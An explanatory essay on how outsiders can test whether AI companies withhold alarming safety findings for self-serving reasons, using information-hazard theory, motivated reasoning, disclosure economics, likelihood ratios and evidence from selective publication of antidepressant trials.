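# When AI firms publish good safety news and withhold bad: testing for self-serving motives

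## What counts as withholding bad news, and what reasons can justify it?

Companies that build large AI models also run many of the tests of how dangerous those models are. For instance, they check whether a model will help someone make a weapon and how easily a user can talk it out of refusing. They publish some of the results, often in a long document released with the model, and keep the rest private. Few outsiders ever see all the results, so it is hard to tell whether a company withheld something because publishing it would be dangerous or because it would make the company look bad.

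In a hypothetical case, an AI company tests two filters meant to stop its chatbot from helping with poisons. The new filter, due out next month, works, but the old one, which runs on the product people use today, fails. The company publishes a report on only the new filter. When a journalist hears about the other test and asks why it wasn't published, the company replies that describing the failure would help poisoners, which could well be true.

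The old filter's failure is an alarming finding, meaning a result or incident that would raise a reasonable reader's estimate of the risk from a firm's AI systems. The new filter's success is a reassuring finding, meaning a result that would lower that estimate. The disclosure gap is the share of alarming findings that a firm withholds minus the share of reassuring findings that it withholds. The invented laboratory withheld its only alarming finding and published its only reassuring one, so its gap is 100 percentage points, though we can infer very little from two findings.

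These definitions sort news by risk because "good news" is ambiguous. If a test shows that a model can break into computers as well as a professional can, the result is alarming, but it also advertises the model to anyone who wants capable software. Publishing an alarming result therefore does not necessarily hurt the firm.

### What exactly stays hidden

The laboratory can withhold bad news at three levels. It can hide that a finding exists, so that nobody outside knows it tested the old filter. It can admit to the test but hide the overall result. Or it can publish the result (the filter failed) and hide only the technical detail, meaning the prompts that got past the filter.

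A firm that redacts a published document can hide a result or a detail, but the black bar shows readers that something was removed. If a finding was never in the document, readers see no sign of it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, lets developers redact their safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The lawyer Jeffrey Glassman, in *California's SB 53*, lists keeping the redacted material for five years among the steps that large developers should take to comply, so somebody could in principle read it later.

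Most of the danger in publishing a bad safety result comes from the details. A poisoner needs the prompt that gets past the chatbot's old filter. Knowing only that the filter fails tells him little he couldn't learn from an afternoon of trying. A school deciding whether to let pupils use the chatbot needs to know that the filter fails, but doesn't need the prompt. So dangerous details are a good reason to withhold those details, but usually a poor reason to withhold the result, and an even worse reason to hide that anyone ran the test.

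MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has published bad safety results without releasing the attacks that produced them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent of responses without jailbreaks to 18.65 percent with them, and indiscriminate weapons was one of the two categories of harm with the largest rise. MLCommons published these results along with an overall grade for each model, the scoring rules and the measured error rate of the automated judge, but withheld the attack prompts, the code and the procedure for turning a plain request into an attack. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can see the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organization has reviewed the attacks.

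Besides limiting hazard, the consortium keeps its test prompts secret to protect the test. Once a prompt is public, a developer can train a model to refuse it and score better without making the model any safer. This scheme is easier for MLCommons than it would be for a firm grading its own product, because the consortium does not sell the models it tests. However, some of the paper's authors work at companies that build them, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

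Sometimes a result is dangerous to publish even without the details. An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) sorted these risks partly by what is passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise from a general idea alone. Demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible, for example, may encourage a capable group to build one, because it now knows the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises even from facts already in print, when someone points an adversary to the most useful of them.

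At MLCommons, Maple and colleagues warn that jailbreak results can show adversaries which systems are vulnerable, and that the risk is greater for open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) because no central owner can patch them. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than a figure pooled across all the models, which still gives the public a result. Such risks justify publishing a coarser number, or perhaps waiting until the firm has fixed the flaw, far more often than they justify publishing nothing.

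Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide information may conclude that the information is worth having. A visible redaction can have this effect. That is a reason to word the text around a redaction carefully, but it is also the best argument for hiding that a finding exists at all.

### The reasons a firm can give

In the invented case, the company cited information hazard as its reason for withholding. If the company is sincere, that reason applies to the prompts that beat the old filter, and also to any parts of the report on the new filter that explain it well enough for someone to get around it. The claim appeals to a firm with something to hide because outsiders cannot easily check whether the withheld material is dangerous without reading it.

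The term "information hazard" is also broad enough to cover harm to a company's own interests. Bostrom includes the risk that a rival obtains a firm's intellectual property, and an "embarrassment hazard", the risk of distress or reputational damage when embarrassing facts come out. He notes that such damage can cost firms billions of dollars. A company could therefore call news of its failed filter an information hazard, and cite the standard paper on the subject, when the only danger is to its share price. Preventing harm to people outside the company can justify withholding information from the public, but protecting the company's reputation is not enough by itself. Bostrom also suggests that anyone thinking of restricting information should consider that such policies have often served special interests.

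Fear of public panic is an unusual reason for withholding findings because it applies only to alarming ones. A firm that sincerely followed it would still show a disclosure gap, and would benefit from that gap, since a calm public keeps buying its products and does not press senators to act. The closest match in Bostrom's list is the "psychological reaction hazard", where information does harm by causing sadness or disappointment. His example is a dying mother who might hear that her son has been killed in a war, which is quite different from a customer learning that a product has a fault. Some results may be so easy to misread that releasing them raw would do damage. But where the problem is partial or misleading information, Bostrom suggests providing more information or choosing a better format and context, and an AI firm can do both.

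A firm that cared only about its trade secrets would guard the technical details behind its successes most closely, and would have little reason to withhold the mere fact that something failed. Competitors would pay much more to learn how the new filter works than how the old one fails. When a company invokes trade secrets mainly over its failures, it is probably protecting sales rather than know-how. There are exceptions, since learning about a failed experiment can save a rival months of work.

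Security, in the sense of protecting systems from attack, is one of the better reasons for withholding bad news, but it applies only to flaws that the firm has not yet repaired. Once the firm has replaced a faulty filter everywhere, for example, revealing that it used to fail endangers hardly anyone. The reason becomes self-interested when the firm never quite finishes the repair, or still calls the flaw too sensitive to mention after fixing it.

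Legal and privacy reasons can justify withholding users' conversations, contracts with partners, and details of ongoing investigations. A company can also cite legal reasons when it wants to keep evidence from people who might sue it. A lawyer who advises silence for that reason is doing the job properly, which makes the self-interest hard for people inside the company to see. Sometimes the law keeps a report from the public but lets the government have it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that reports of critical safety incidents under SB 53 are exempt from the state's Public Records Act, although the authorities may share them with the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. It therefore matters from whom a firm has withheld a finding, since telling a regulator but not the newspapers is quite different from telling nobody.

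Firms can also have an honest reason to keep some embarrassing material private. Bostrom cites a study of the committee that sets American interest rates, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Federal Reserve began to publish detailed transcripts of their meetings. Researchers might likewise write fewer drafts and worried emails if they expected all of them to become public. This argument supports keeping such documents private, but it does not obviously justify withholding test results.

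The last reason for withholding a result is that it is not yet confirmed. Early results are often wrong, and a false alarm misleads people just as a false reassurance does. MLCommons uses this reason sincerely. It publishes no scores for individual models within each category of harm because such sensitive findings should come with a margin of error, which it cannot yet calculate properly. Its automated judge errs more often than the target allows, and each category rests on only 24 starting prompts. Maple and colleagues apply the rule to every category, regardless of which models would look good or bad, and say what has to improve before the scores are published. An insincere or merely hopeful firm publishes good results after one run but requires more runs before publishing bad ones.

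### Pretext and rationalization

Suppose the invented company's stated reason for silence about the old filter was not the real one. The managers may have known that the prompts were harmless and said "hazard" because it sounded better than "embarrassing". A stated reason that the speaker knows is not the real one is a pretext. Or the managers may have wanted to keep the failure private, looked for a reason, found the hazard, and sincerely believed in it from then on. A reason that someone finds after making a self-interested choice, and then sincerely believes, is a rationalization.

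*The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), gave the classic account of how people come to believe what they want to believe. Kunda argued that they try to be rational and to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their wish biases which supporting facts and rules they recall. They do not notice this bias or realize that they have recalled only part of what they know, and they might have argued the opposite just as easily had they wanted the opposite. If they cannot find enough support, they generally give up and accept the unwelcome conclusion.

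If that is right, self-serving secrecy should be most common in doubtful cases. A company will struggle to convince itself that disclosing a typing error in a manual would endanger the public, but it could make a respectable argument for keeping a failed poison filter secret. The excuse that a result is "not yet confirmed" looks especially open to this bias. Kunda reports that people found fewer methodological strengths in scientific studies when they had a motive to disbelieve the conclusions, and she suggests that a motivated person may keep asking critical questions. It is proper for a laboratory to ask whether a method is faulty or the results are weak, but it would be biased to ask only about unwelcome results.

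Kunda thought the evidence that wishes sway conclusions was strong, but she called the case for her proposed mechanism, a biased search of memory, "by no means ironclad". *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews three questions that are still open. Dan Kahan, who studies motivated reasoning, points out in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that expert scientists are at least sometimes prone to it, even in slow and deliberate analysis. Most of this work concerns individuals, but in a company, an executive may offer a reason knowing it is weak, and an engineer may then repeat it to a journalist in good faith.

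Knowing that a firm is sincere is therefore not enough to judge whether it should have withheld a result. An investigator who interviewed the laboratory's staff or read their messages might find only honest people worried about poisoners, and the public would still not know that the filter on their phones does not work. A cynical manager can also cite a hazard he does not believe in and turn out to be right about it. Outsiders can look for whether self-interest shaped the firm's choices, which should show in the pattern of those choices whether or not anyone lied.

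People tend to judge research more harshly when it contradicts their views. In an experiment that Kunda describes, telling people to be objective made no difference, but asking them what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite removed the bias.

Looking for a pattern also requires a stated reason for withholding that is specific enough for a company to violate, and companies may not give one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has kept a promise worded this way. A policy of withholding details "where appropriate" would have the same problem.

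Once a firm has given a definite reason for withholding a finding, outsiders can test it in three ways. In the symmetry test, they check whether the firm withholds alarming and reassuring findings at the same rate when the findings are equally hazardous. For the laboratory, this means checking whether it would have withheld an equally revealing report if the old filter had passed. In the consistency test, they check whether the firm follows its stated reason wherever that reason applies, even when doing so would hurt the firm. The laboratory would face this situation if its report on the new filter also contained something a poisoner could use. In the outcome test, they check whether the withheld material proves hazardous or merely embarrassing once an outsider has seen it.

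## What can outsiders infer from a firm's silence?

Running these tests requires some knowledge of what a firm has withheld, but outsiders often know only that the firm has published nothing. Economists have studied what a buyer can infer from a seller's silence, and under some conditions the buyer can infer almost everything the seller withheld.

Suppose the invented laboratory measures what share of dangerous requests its poison filter blocks. Customers know the laboratory has run the test, and they think every score from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. The laboratory wants them to think as highly of the filter as possible. Publishing the score costs nothing, but the laboratory can't lie about it because anyone can check it. It can only choose whether to publish.

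At first, customers might assume that a silent laboratory is average and that its filter blocks 50 percent. Any laboratory that scored above 50 then loses by keeping quiet, so it publishes. Customers conclude that a silent laboratory scored below 50, which makes its expected score 25. Laboratories that scored between 25 and 50 now do better by publishing, and once they do, the expected score of the silent ones drops to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until every laboratory has a reason to publish except one whose filter blocks nothing, and customers read silence as a score of zero.

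*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, because with three apples inside he could have said "at least three" and charged more. The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said seven. Likewise, when a laboratory announces that its filter blocks "more than half" of dangerous requests, customers should assume it blocks barely more than half.

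Buyers in Grossman's model can judge a product without any past experience of the seller, by asking what a seller with a better product would have said. Grossman studied a single seller of a new product, with no competitors or repeat customers, because people know least about new products and such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead them. A company releasing a new AI model is in a similar position, except that it has competitors and repeat customers.

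*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyzes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can hide any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman presents his best results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one presented. A safety report has limited room too. If a laboratory ran forty tests and reported ten, a reader should assume that the other thirty went no better than the worst of the ten. This assumption keeps him from being misled, but he can make it only if he knows that the laboratory ran forty tests.

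The argument also depends on claims that somebody can check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A company's statement that its model is "safe" has the same problem. Grossman showed that a guarantee can sometimes replace a checkable claim. A carmaker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so buyers can draw conclusions if the carmaker refuses to offer a full warranty. An AI company that couldn't safely publish its test results might offer to pay for any harm its model caused. The comparison is imperfect because Grossman assumed that buyers don't influence whether the product fails, while a chatbot's users can strongly influence whether it helps to poison someone.

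### When silence has another explanation

Milgrom acknowledged that his result holds only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something. In effect, the buyer must be able to verify the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Outsiders can rarely verify such a claim from an AI company.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. His explanation, which Smith sets out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for one with no news.

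In the laboratory's case, suppose half of all laboratories never ran the test, and customers expect those laboratories' filters to block 50 percent of dangerous requests on average. Under Dye's model with these numbers, laboratories that ran the test and scored below about 41 keep quiet, and customers rate every silent laboratory at 41. About seven in ten of the silent laboratories never tested, and the rest are hiding scores that average 21, so 41 is the correct average for the group. A laboratory whose filter blocks only 5 percent gets the same rating as the others. Part of its gain is matched by a loss to laboratories that truly have nothing to report, which customers now rate at 41 instead of 50.

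If customers have even a small doubt about whether the firm has a result, it can benefit from hiding a bad one. If only one laboratory in ten had not run the test, customers would rate a silent laboratory at 24, well below 41 but still well above zero.

A firm can also hide bad results when its tests are sometimes inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller with such tests. He announces high quality when he finds it and otherwise says nothing, so buyers cannot tell his bad results from his inconclusive ones. An AI company that calls a result "not yet confirmed" may likewise be hiding a bad result, or the result may really be unconfirmed.

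If Dye is right, outsiders benefit from knowing which tests a firm has run, even if they never see the results. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye later modeled investors who might find out whether a firm had received information. The more likely they were to find out, the worse the news had to be before the firm withheld it. However, a firm could respond by not running tests that might go badly.

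A firm may also stay silent because publishing itself would harm it. In a model that Verrecchia published in 1983, disclosing information has this effect, for instance because competitors learn from it. Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)* that the manager then withholds any news below a certain threshold. Suppose that publishing its score hurts a laboratory like ours as much as losing 10 points would. Laboratories that scored below 20 stay silent, and customers rate them at 10, the average of scores from 0 to 20. A laboratory that scored exactly 20 is left with the equivalent of 10 whether it publishes or not. Customers are right to infer that a silent laboratory has a poor score, but would be wrong to assume that its filter blocks nothing.

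Smith mentions a common criticism of this model, that it treats the cost of disclosure as the same whatever the firm has to disclose. With AI safety findings, the cost would often depend on the content. An account of how a filter fails is usually more useful to a poisoner than an account of how it succeeds. A firm that cared about the public would consider the harm that publishing could do to other people, so it would have more reason to withhold alarming findings than reassuring ones.

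Disclosing good news can also hurt a firm. A firm that reports strong demand for its product may attract new competitors, and Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which firms disclose only moderate results for a similar reason. A laboratory might likewise keep quiet about a filter that works so well that competitors would copy it.

Outsiders can usually tell which of these explanations is more plausible. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, as when they black out parts of a contract they must file with the regulator, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for their silence. Dye's explanation fits better when investors can't tell whether a result exists, as with a clinical trial that could finish at any time. By the same logic, a reader who sees a redacted passage in an AI company's safety document should ask whom publishing it would harm, and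 how. Dye's explanation fits findings that the company never mentioned.

*Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) later combined the two explanations in a model where investors have some private information of their own. The manager still publishes only sufficiently good news, whether disclosure is costly or investors are unsure what the manager knows. Public information can also lead the firm to voluntarily disclose more, contrary to the common intuition that it makes the firm's own disclosures less necessary. Independent testing of AI models might have a similar effect, though the result comes from a model of stock trading.

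Managers release bad news more often than such models can explain. According to Smith, the models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but a manager may want a reputation for candor or fear a lawsuit for staying silent. An AI company can have the same reasons for publishing an alarming finding, so publishing one doesn't prove that the company puts the public first.

### Do people read silence sceptically enough?

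Unravelling works only if the audience is suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* with a simple game. A sender had private information and decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Both also stated their beliefs, so the experimenters could check whether players acted on what they expected of each other.

Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had left out, so staying quiet was a sensible choice for the senders who did it, and unraveling stopped short of full disclosure.

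Jin and colleagues note that they found this lack of scepticism in the absence of repeated feedback. People who use AI products get very little feedback about what firms leave unpublished. Someone who assumes that an unpublished test went fine will probably never hear otherwise unless an employee leaks the result or a court orders its release, and by then the product may have been replaced. The public may well be too slow to suspect that unpublished results are bad, but that does not mean people should be quicker to accuse firms of bad faith.

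### From bad news to a bad motive

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, every seller wants the best deal he can get, so buyers know his motive and use his silence to infer the quality of his product. When an AI firm withholds safety findings, we also want to know whether it is protecting the public or itself. Either motive could lead it to withhold the same alarming result, so we need to compare what an honest firm would have withheld with what a self-serving one would have.

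A hypothetical firm has 40 safety findings, 20 alarming and 20 reassuring. An investigator with access to all of them works out which would be hazardous to publish.

| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 20 | 20 |
| Truly hazardous | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless | 10 | 18 |
| Withheld by the firm | 12 (60%) | 2 (10%) |

The firm has withheld 60 percent of its alarming findings and 10 percent of its reassuring ones, a disclosure gap of 50 percentage points. This looks damning because, if the firm had picked 14 findings to withhold at random, it would have had only about a 1 in 900 chance of including 12 or more alarming ones.

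Alarming findings are more often hazardous here, which accounts for most of the gap. An honest firm that withheld every hazardous finding and nothing else would have withheld 10 of the 20 alarming findings and 2 of the 20 reassuring ones, or 50 percent against 10 percent, a gap of 40 points. The real firm's gap is only 10 points larger, and that difference comes from two findings.

We can answer the objection by comparing findings that are equally hazardous, as the symmetry test requires. The simplest way is to look only at the harmless ones, which the firm has no safety reason to withhold. Suppose all 12 hazardous findings are among the 14 the firm withheld. Then it withheld 2 of its 10 harmless alarming findings and none of its 18 harmless reassuring ones.

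That pattern could easily be chance. If the firm had withheld 2 of the 28 harmless findings at random, both would be alarming about one time in eight. By a one-sided Fisher exact test, the probability is 10/28 for the first finding times 9/27 for the second, or about 0.12.

However, the investigator has to check which findings the firm withheld, because much worse behavior can produce the same headline figures. Suppose instead that the firm published two of its hazardous alarming findings, perhaps because they made the model look capable. It still withheld 12 alarming findings, so 4 of them must have been harmless. The percentages are still 60 and 10, but if the firm had randomly chosen 4 harmless findings to withhold, the chance that all 4 would be alarming is about 0.01.

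The comparison also fails if the firm decides what counts as hazardous. It could declare all 14 withheld findings hazardous, including the two that were merely embarrassing, and would then appear to have published every finding that was safe to publish. A person who did not know whether each finding was alarming or reassuring would judge hazard better, but it is hard to hide the result when the finding is that a filter failed. The judge could instead ask whether the same technical details would be dangerous if the result had gone the other way, which is the kind of question that removed people's bias in the experiment Kunda describes.

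Sorting findings into "hazardous" and "harmless" is also crude. Among the findings a judge calls harmless, the alarming ones may still be more hazardous than the rest, so a careful firm might withhold more of them without considering its reputation. Finer grades of hazard would help, but with only 40 findings, each grade would soon contain too few to compare.

### How strongly do the numbers point to self-interest?

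A Fisher test measures how surprising a pattern would be if the firm treated both kinds of harmless finding alike, but not how well self-interest would explain the pattern. For that we need a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the firm is self-serving divided by its probability if the firm is honest. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times as likely if the firm is self-serving as if it is honest. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change our minds, and a ratio below 1 favors honesty.

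Milgrom used likelihood ratios to define good and bad news. By Bayes' theorem, we should multiply our prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence to get our new odds. Two people who start with different suspicions about a firm will still disagree after hearing the same news, but they should adjust their odds by the same factor if they agree on the ratio.

To calculate one, we have to say how each kind of firm behaves. Suppose an honest firm misjudges and withholds 5 percent of its harmless findings. A self-serving firm withholds 40 percent of its harmless findings when they are alarming, and otherwise acts like the honest one. We are modeling only what the firm withholds, so it may sincerely believe its excuses.

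The self-serving firm withholds 40 percent of harmless alarming findings and the honest firm 5 percent, so each one withheld is eight times as likely to come from the self-serving firm as from the honest one. Each one published counts in the firm's favor, because the self-serving firm publishes 60 percent of them and the honest firm 95 percent, a ratio of about 0.63. A record of two withheld and eight published is therefore 8² × 0.63⁸, or about 1.6, times as likely from the self-serving firm. Harmless reassuring findings don't affect this result because both firms treat them identically.

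If the firm withheld 2 of its 10 harmless alarming findings, the evidence barely favors self-interest. If it withheld 4 of 10, the ratio is about 260, which is very strong evidence of self-interest.

These results depend heavily on the 5 percent figure. Judging hazards is hard, so an honest but cautious firm might wrongly withhold 20 percent of its harmless findings. The self-serving firm would then be only twice as likely as the honest firm to withhold each harmless alarming finding, and the ratios would shrink.

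| Harmless alarming findings withheld, out of 10 | Ratio if honest firms err 5% of the time | Ratio if honest firms err 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 260 | 2.8 |

An outsider might start out thinking that one firm in five is self-serving. If she then sees a firm withhold 4 of 10 results, and honest firms err 5 percent of the time, she should become about 98 percent sure that this firm is self-serving. If honest firms err 20 percent of the time, she should put the chance at only about 42 percent. If they err that often and the firm withheld only 2 of 10, her estimate should fall from 20 percent to about 9 percent.

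The harmless reassuring findings can help outsiders judge which error rate is realistic. A firm that wrongly withheld 20 percent of all harmless findings would have only about a 2 percent chance of publishing all 18 of the reassuring ones, compared with about 40 percent for a firm that erred 5 percent of the time. The clean record on reassuring findings is therefore evidence against the excuse that the firm is overcautious about everything. But the firm might be overcautious only about findings that look dangerous, as alarming ones tend to. In that case, outsiders could not use its record on reassuring findings to infer how often it honestly errs on alarming ones. It would be better to measure that rate directly, for instance by having careful people with no stake in the firm judge the same findings and counting how often they withhold harmless ones by mistake.

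The ratio also depends on how much bad news a self-serving firm is assumed to hide. The earlier figure of 1.6 assumes it hides 40 percent of its harmless bad news, which may be too high. If it hides only 20 percent, and an honest firm withholds 5 percent by mistake, a self-serving firm is about 4 times as likely as an honest one to withhold 2 of 10 harmless bad results. The ratio rises because 2 of 10 matches a 20 percent rate better than a 40 percent rate.

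The calculation also treats every finding as a separate decision. If the four harmless alarming findings all came from one report, and a manager withheld the whole report after a single meeting, the firm made only one suspicious decision. If we count that as one decision to withhold and the other six findings as six decisions to publish, the ratio falls from 260 to about 0.5, even with the 5 percent error rate. An investigator should therefore count decisions rather than findings where possible, which requires finding out who decided what and when.

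Most outsiders cannot do any of this, because they see only what the firm has published, which in this example is 8 alarming findings and 18 reassuring ones. They would see the same thing if the firm had made only 26 findings and published them all.

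## How has withholding of bad news been measured in other fields?

An outsider who sees only a firm's 26 published findings could work out its disclosure gap if she had a list of all 40. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a list for drug trials. A company seeking approval to sell a drug must register every trial it intends to use in its application, say in advance how it will measure success, and later hand over the results, including the raw data. Medical journals print only what researchers submit and editors accept, so anyone who compares the FDA's list with the journals can count the trials that were never published.

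### Counting every trial

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared FDA reviews with journal articles for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers looked for a journal article on each trial. When they couldn't find one, they asked the drug's maker, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. If that also failed, they counted the trial as unpublished.

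The FDA had judged each trial by the main measure of success the company chose beforehand. Turner and colleagues called a trial "questionable" if the FDA considered it neither positive nor clearly negative, for instance because the drug failed on the main measure but did well on several secondary ones.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive anyway | Unpublished |
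|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

If we count negative and questionable antidepressant trials as bad news, 22 of 36 bad results went unpublished (61 percent), compared with 1 of 38 good ones (3 percent). News that an antidepressant failed doesn't help anyone cause harm, so this gap can't be explained by bad results being more dangerous to publish, as a similar gap at an AI firm might be.

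The gap grows to 89 points if we also count as withheld the 11 trials whose published articles made the results look better than they were. Nine of those articles left out the disappointing result on the main measure, and the other two gave it less prominence than a more flattering one. By this count, 92 percent of the bad results were withheld. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 successes, or 94 percent, but the FDA found that only 51 percent of all the trials, published or not, had succeeded. When Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials, the drugs worked better than a placebo, but their average benefit looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

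Later work found a similar pattern among more antidepressants. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer drugs, for a total of 105. Of the positive trials, 98 percent were published, compared with 48 percent of the others.

The evidence is weaker for antipsychotics. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* used the same method on 24 trials. Three of the 8 disappointing trials were unpublished, against 1 of the 16 positive ones, but a Fisher test gave a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could plausibly be chance. The researchers then reclassified the one unpublished positive trial as questionable, partly because the drug had done worse in it than an older drug, and the p-value fell to 0.012. With so few trials, the statistical conclusion depended on whether one result counted as bad news. An investigator with a few dozen findings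 from an AI firm would have the same problem, and should decide which findings are alarming before learning which ones the firm published.

Turner's count has flaws too. The researchers excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in a combined article. This may overstate how much the companies withheld, but a combined article can also hide a failed trial by averaging its results with those of successful ones. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, investigated whether such articles are themselves a form of reporting bias. Turner and colleagues also measured only how well the drugs worked, not whether companies had hidden side effects.

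### What a complete count would require from an AI firm

To allow the same measurement, an AI firm would have to give someone outside the company a list of all its safety tests, each entered before it ran. Each entry would name the model, the date and the main measure of success. The firm would later add the result and say what it had published and where. It cannot register incidents in advance, so it would have to log them when it discovered them.

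Naming the main measure beforehand matters because a firm can test a model for the same danger in five ways and headline the best result without reporting anything false. An investigator who had a list of the tests but no record of which one was meant to be the main measure would have trouble proving that the firm had switched.

An incomplete list can bias the result, because the missing entries are unlikely to be a random sample. The hypothetical firm withheld 12 of its 20 alarming findings and 2 of its 20 reassuring ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If it had left 8 of the withheld alarming findings off the list, an investigator would see 12 alarming findings, 4 of them withheld, and calculate a gap of 23 points. The firm could also pad the full list with 40 trivial alarming findings and publish them all, which would cut the share of alarming findings withheld from 60 percent to 20 percent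 without revealing anything it wanted to hide.

So the list needs a rule about what counts as a test, and the rule can't depend on the result. Such a rule is harder to write for AI than for medicine, because a drug trial involves many patients, whereas an engineer can run an automated test on a chatbot several times in a morning and remember only the last attempt. A workable rule might be to register every test whose result could affect whether the firm releases a model, and to keep computer logs of the rest for spot checks.

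Even drug trial registers are incomplete. The FDA's list covers only the trials that a company intends to use in an application, and the company may run others. *Trial Publication after Registration in ClinicalTrials.Gov* found that many entries in a public trial register lacked basic information such as the end date or the primary outcome, which limited the register's usefulness for detecting selective publication.

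### Inferring delay from share prices

Investors don't know everything a company's managers know, so *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) examined how far share prices moved when news came out.

Suppose a company receives three pieces of good news and three pieces of bad news during a year, each worth 2 percent of its share price. The manager announces each piece of good news as it arrives, and the shares rise by 2 percent each time. He holds back the bad news, hoping that something will offset it, but nothing does. He then announces it all at once, and the shares fall by 6 percent. Someone who saw only the announcements would find that the average fall was three times the average rise. If some of the good news had leaked beforehand, the rises on the days of the announcements would be even smaller.

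Kothari and colleagues applied this reasoning to changes in dividends and to managers' forecasts of earnings. Investors reacted more strongly to bad news than to good, and the researchers concluded that managers on average delay bad news. According to *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, the difference shrank after the United States introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stopped companies from giving favored investors news early. That fits the idea that good news used to leak before companies announced it.

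But the method assumes that investors price news sensibly. If they panic at bad news, prices will fall further than they rise even when managers announce everything on the day they learn it. The review says the paper rules out four competing explanations but still relies on an efficient market. The method also can't detect bad news that a manager kept hidden, because there was no announcement to move the price.

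Fear of lawsuits can instead lead managers to disclose very bad results early, because shareholders tend to sue after a sudden fall in the share price. Skinner examined this in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), using a random sample of 93 NASDAQ companies from 1981 to 1990. Voluntary disclosures about earnings were rare, about one for every ten quarterly announcements. But managers made them before about a quarter of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than a tenth of other earnings announcements. They were also vaguer about bad news, tending to describe the current quarter in words, whereas for good news they usually gave a figure or a range for the year's earnings per share.

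Skinner also found that share prices moved more on bad news than on good, a pattern that Kothari and colleagues later read as a sign of delay. It could also arise without delay. If managers volunteer good news of every size but warn only about severe problems, the average piece of bad news will be bigger, and so will the fall in share price. Both explanations could be true, since a manager might delay disclosing a mild disappointment in the hope of a better month, but disclose a severe one for fear of being sued.

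Kasznik and Lev (1995), in *To Warn or Not to Warn*, studied what companies disclosed before a large earnings surprise, good or bad. Half said nothing, and fewer than one in ten gave a numerical forecast of earnings or sales. Companies with disappointing earnings were more likely to speak up than those with good earnings.

It is hard to tell whether early warnings prevent lawsuits. Skinner (1997), in *Earnings Disclosures and Stockholder Lawsuits*, found more voluntary disclosures in quarters that led to lawsuits than in quarters that didn't. He attributed this to the news itself, since managers have more reason to warn investors when results are very bad. A later study looked at how early companies released their bad news. Mergenthaler, one of its researchers, says in Spokane Journal of Business' *Releasing bad earnings news early could deter lawsuits* that companies that avoided lawsuits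 had on average revealed more than 55 percent of their bad news by halfway through the quarter, while companies that were sued had revealed less than 25 percent.

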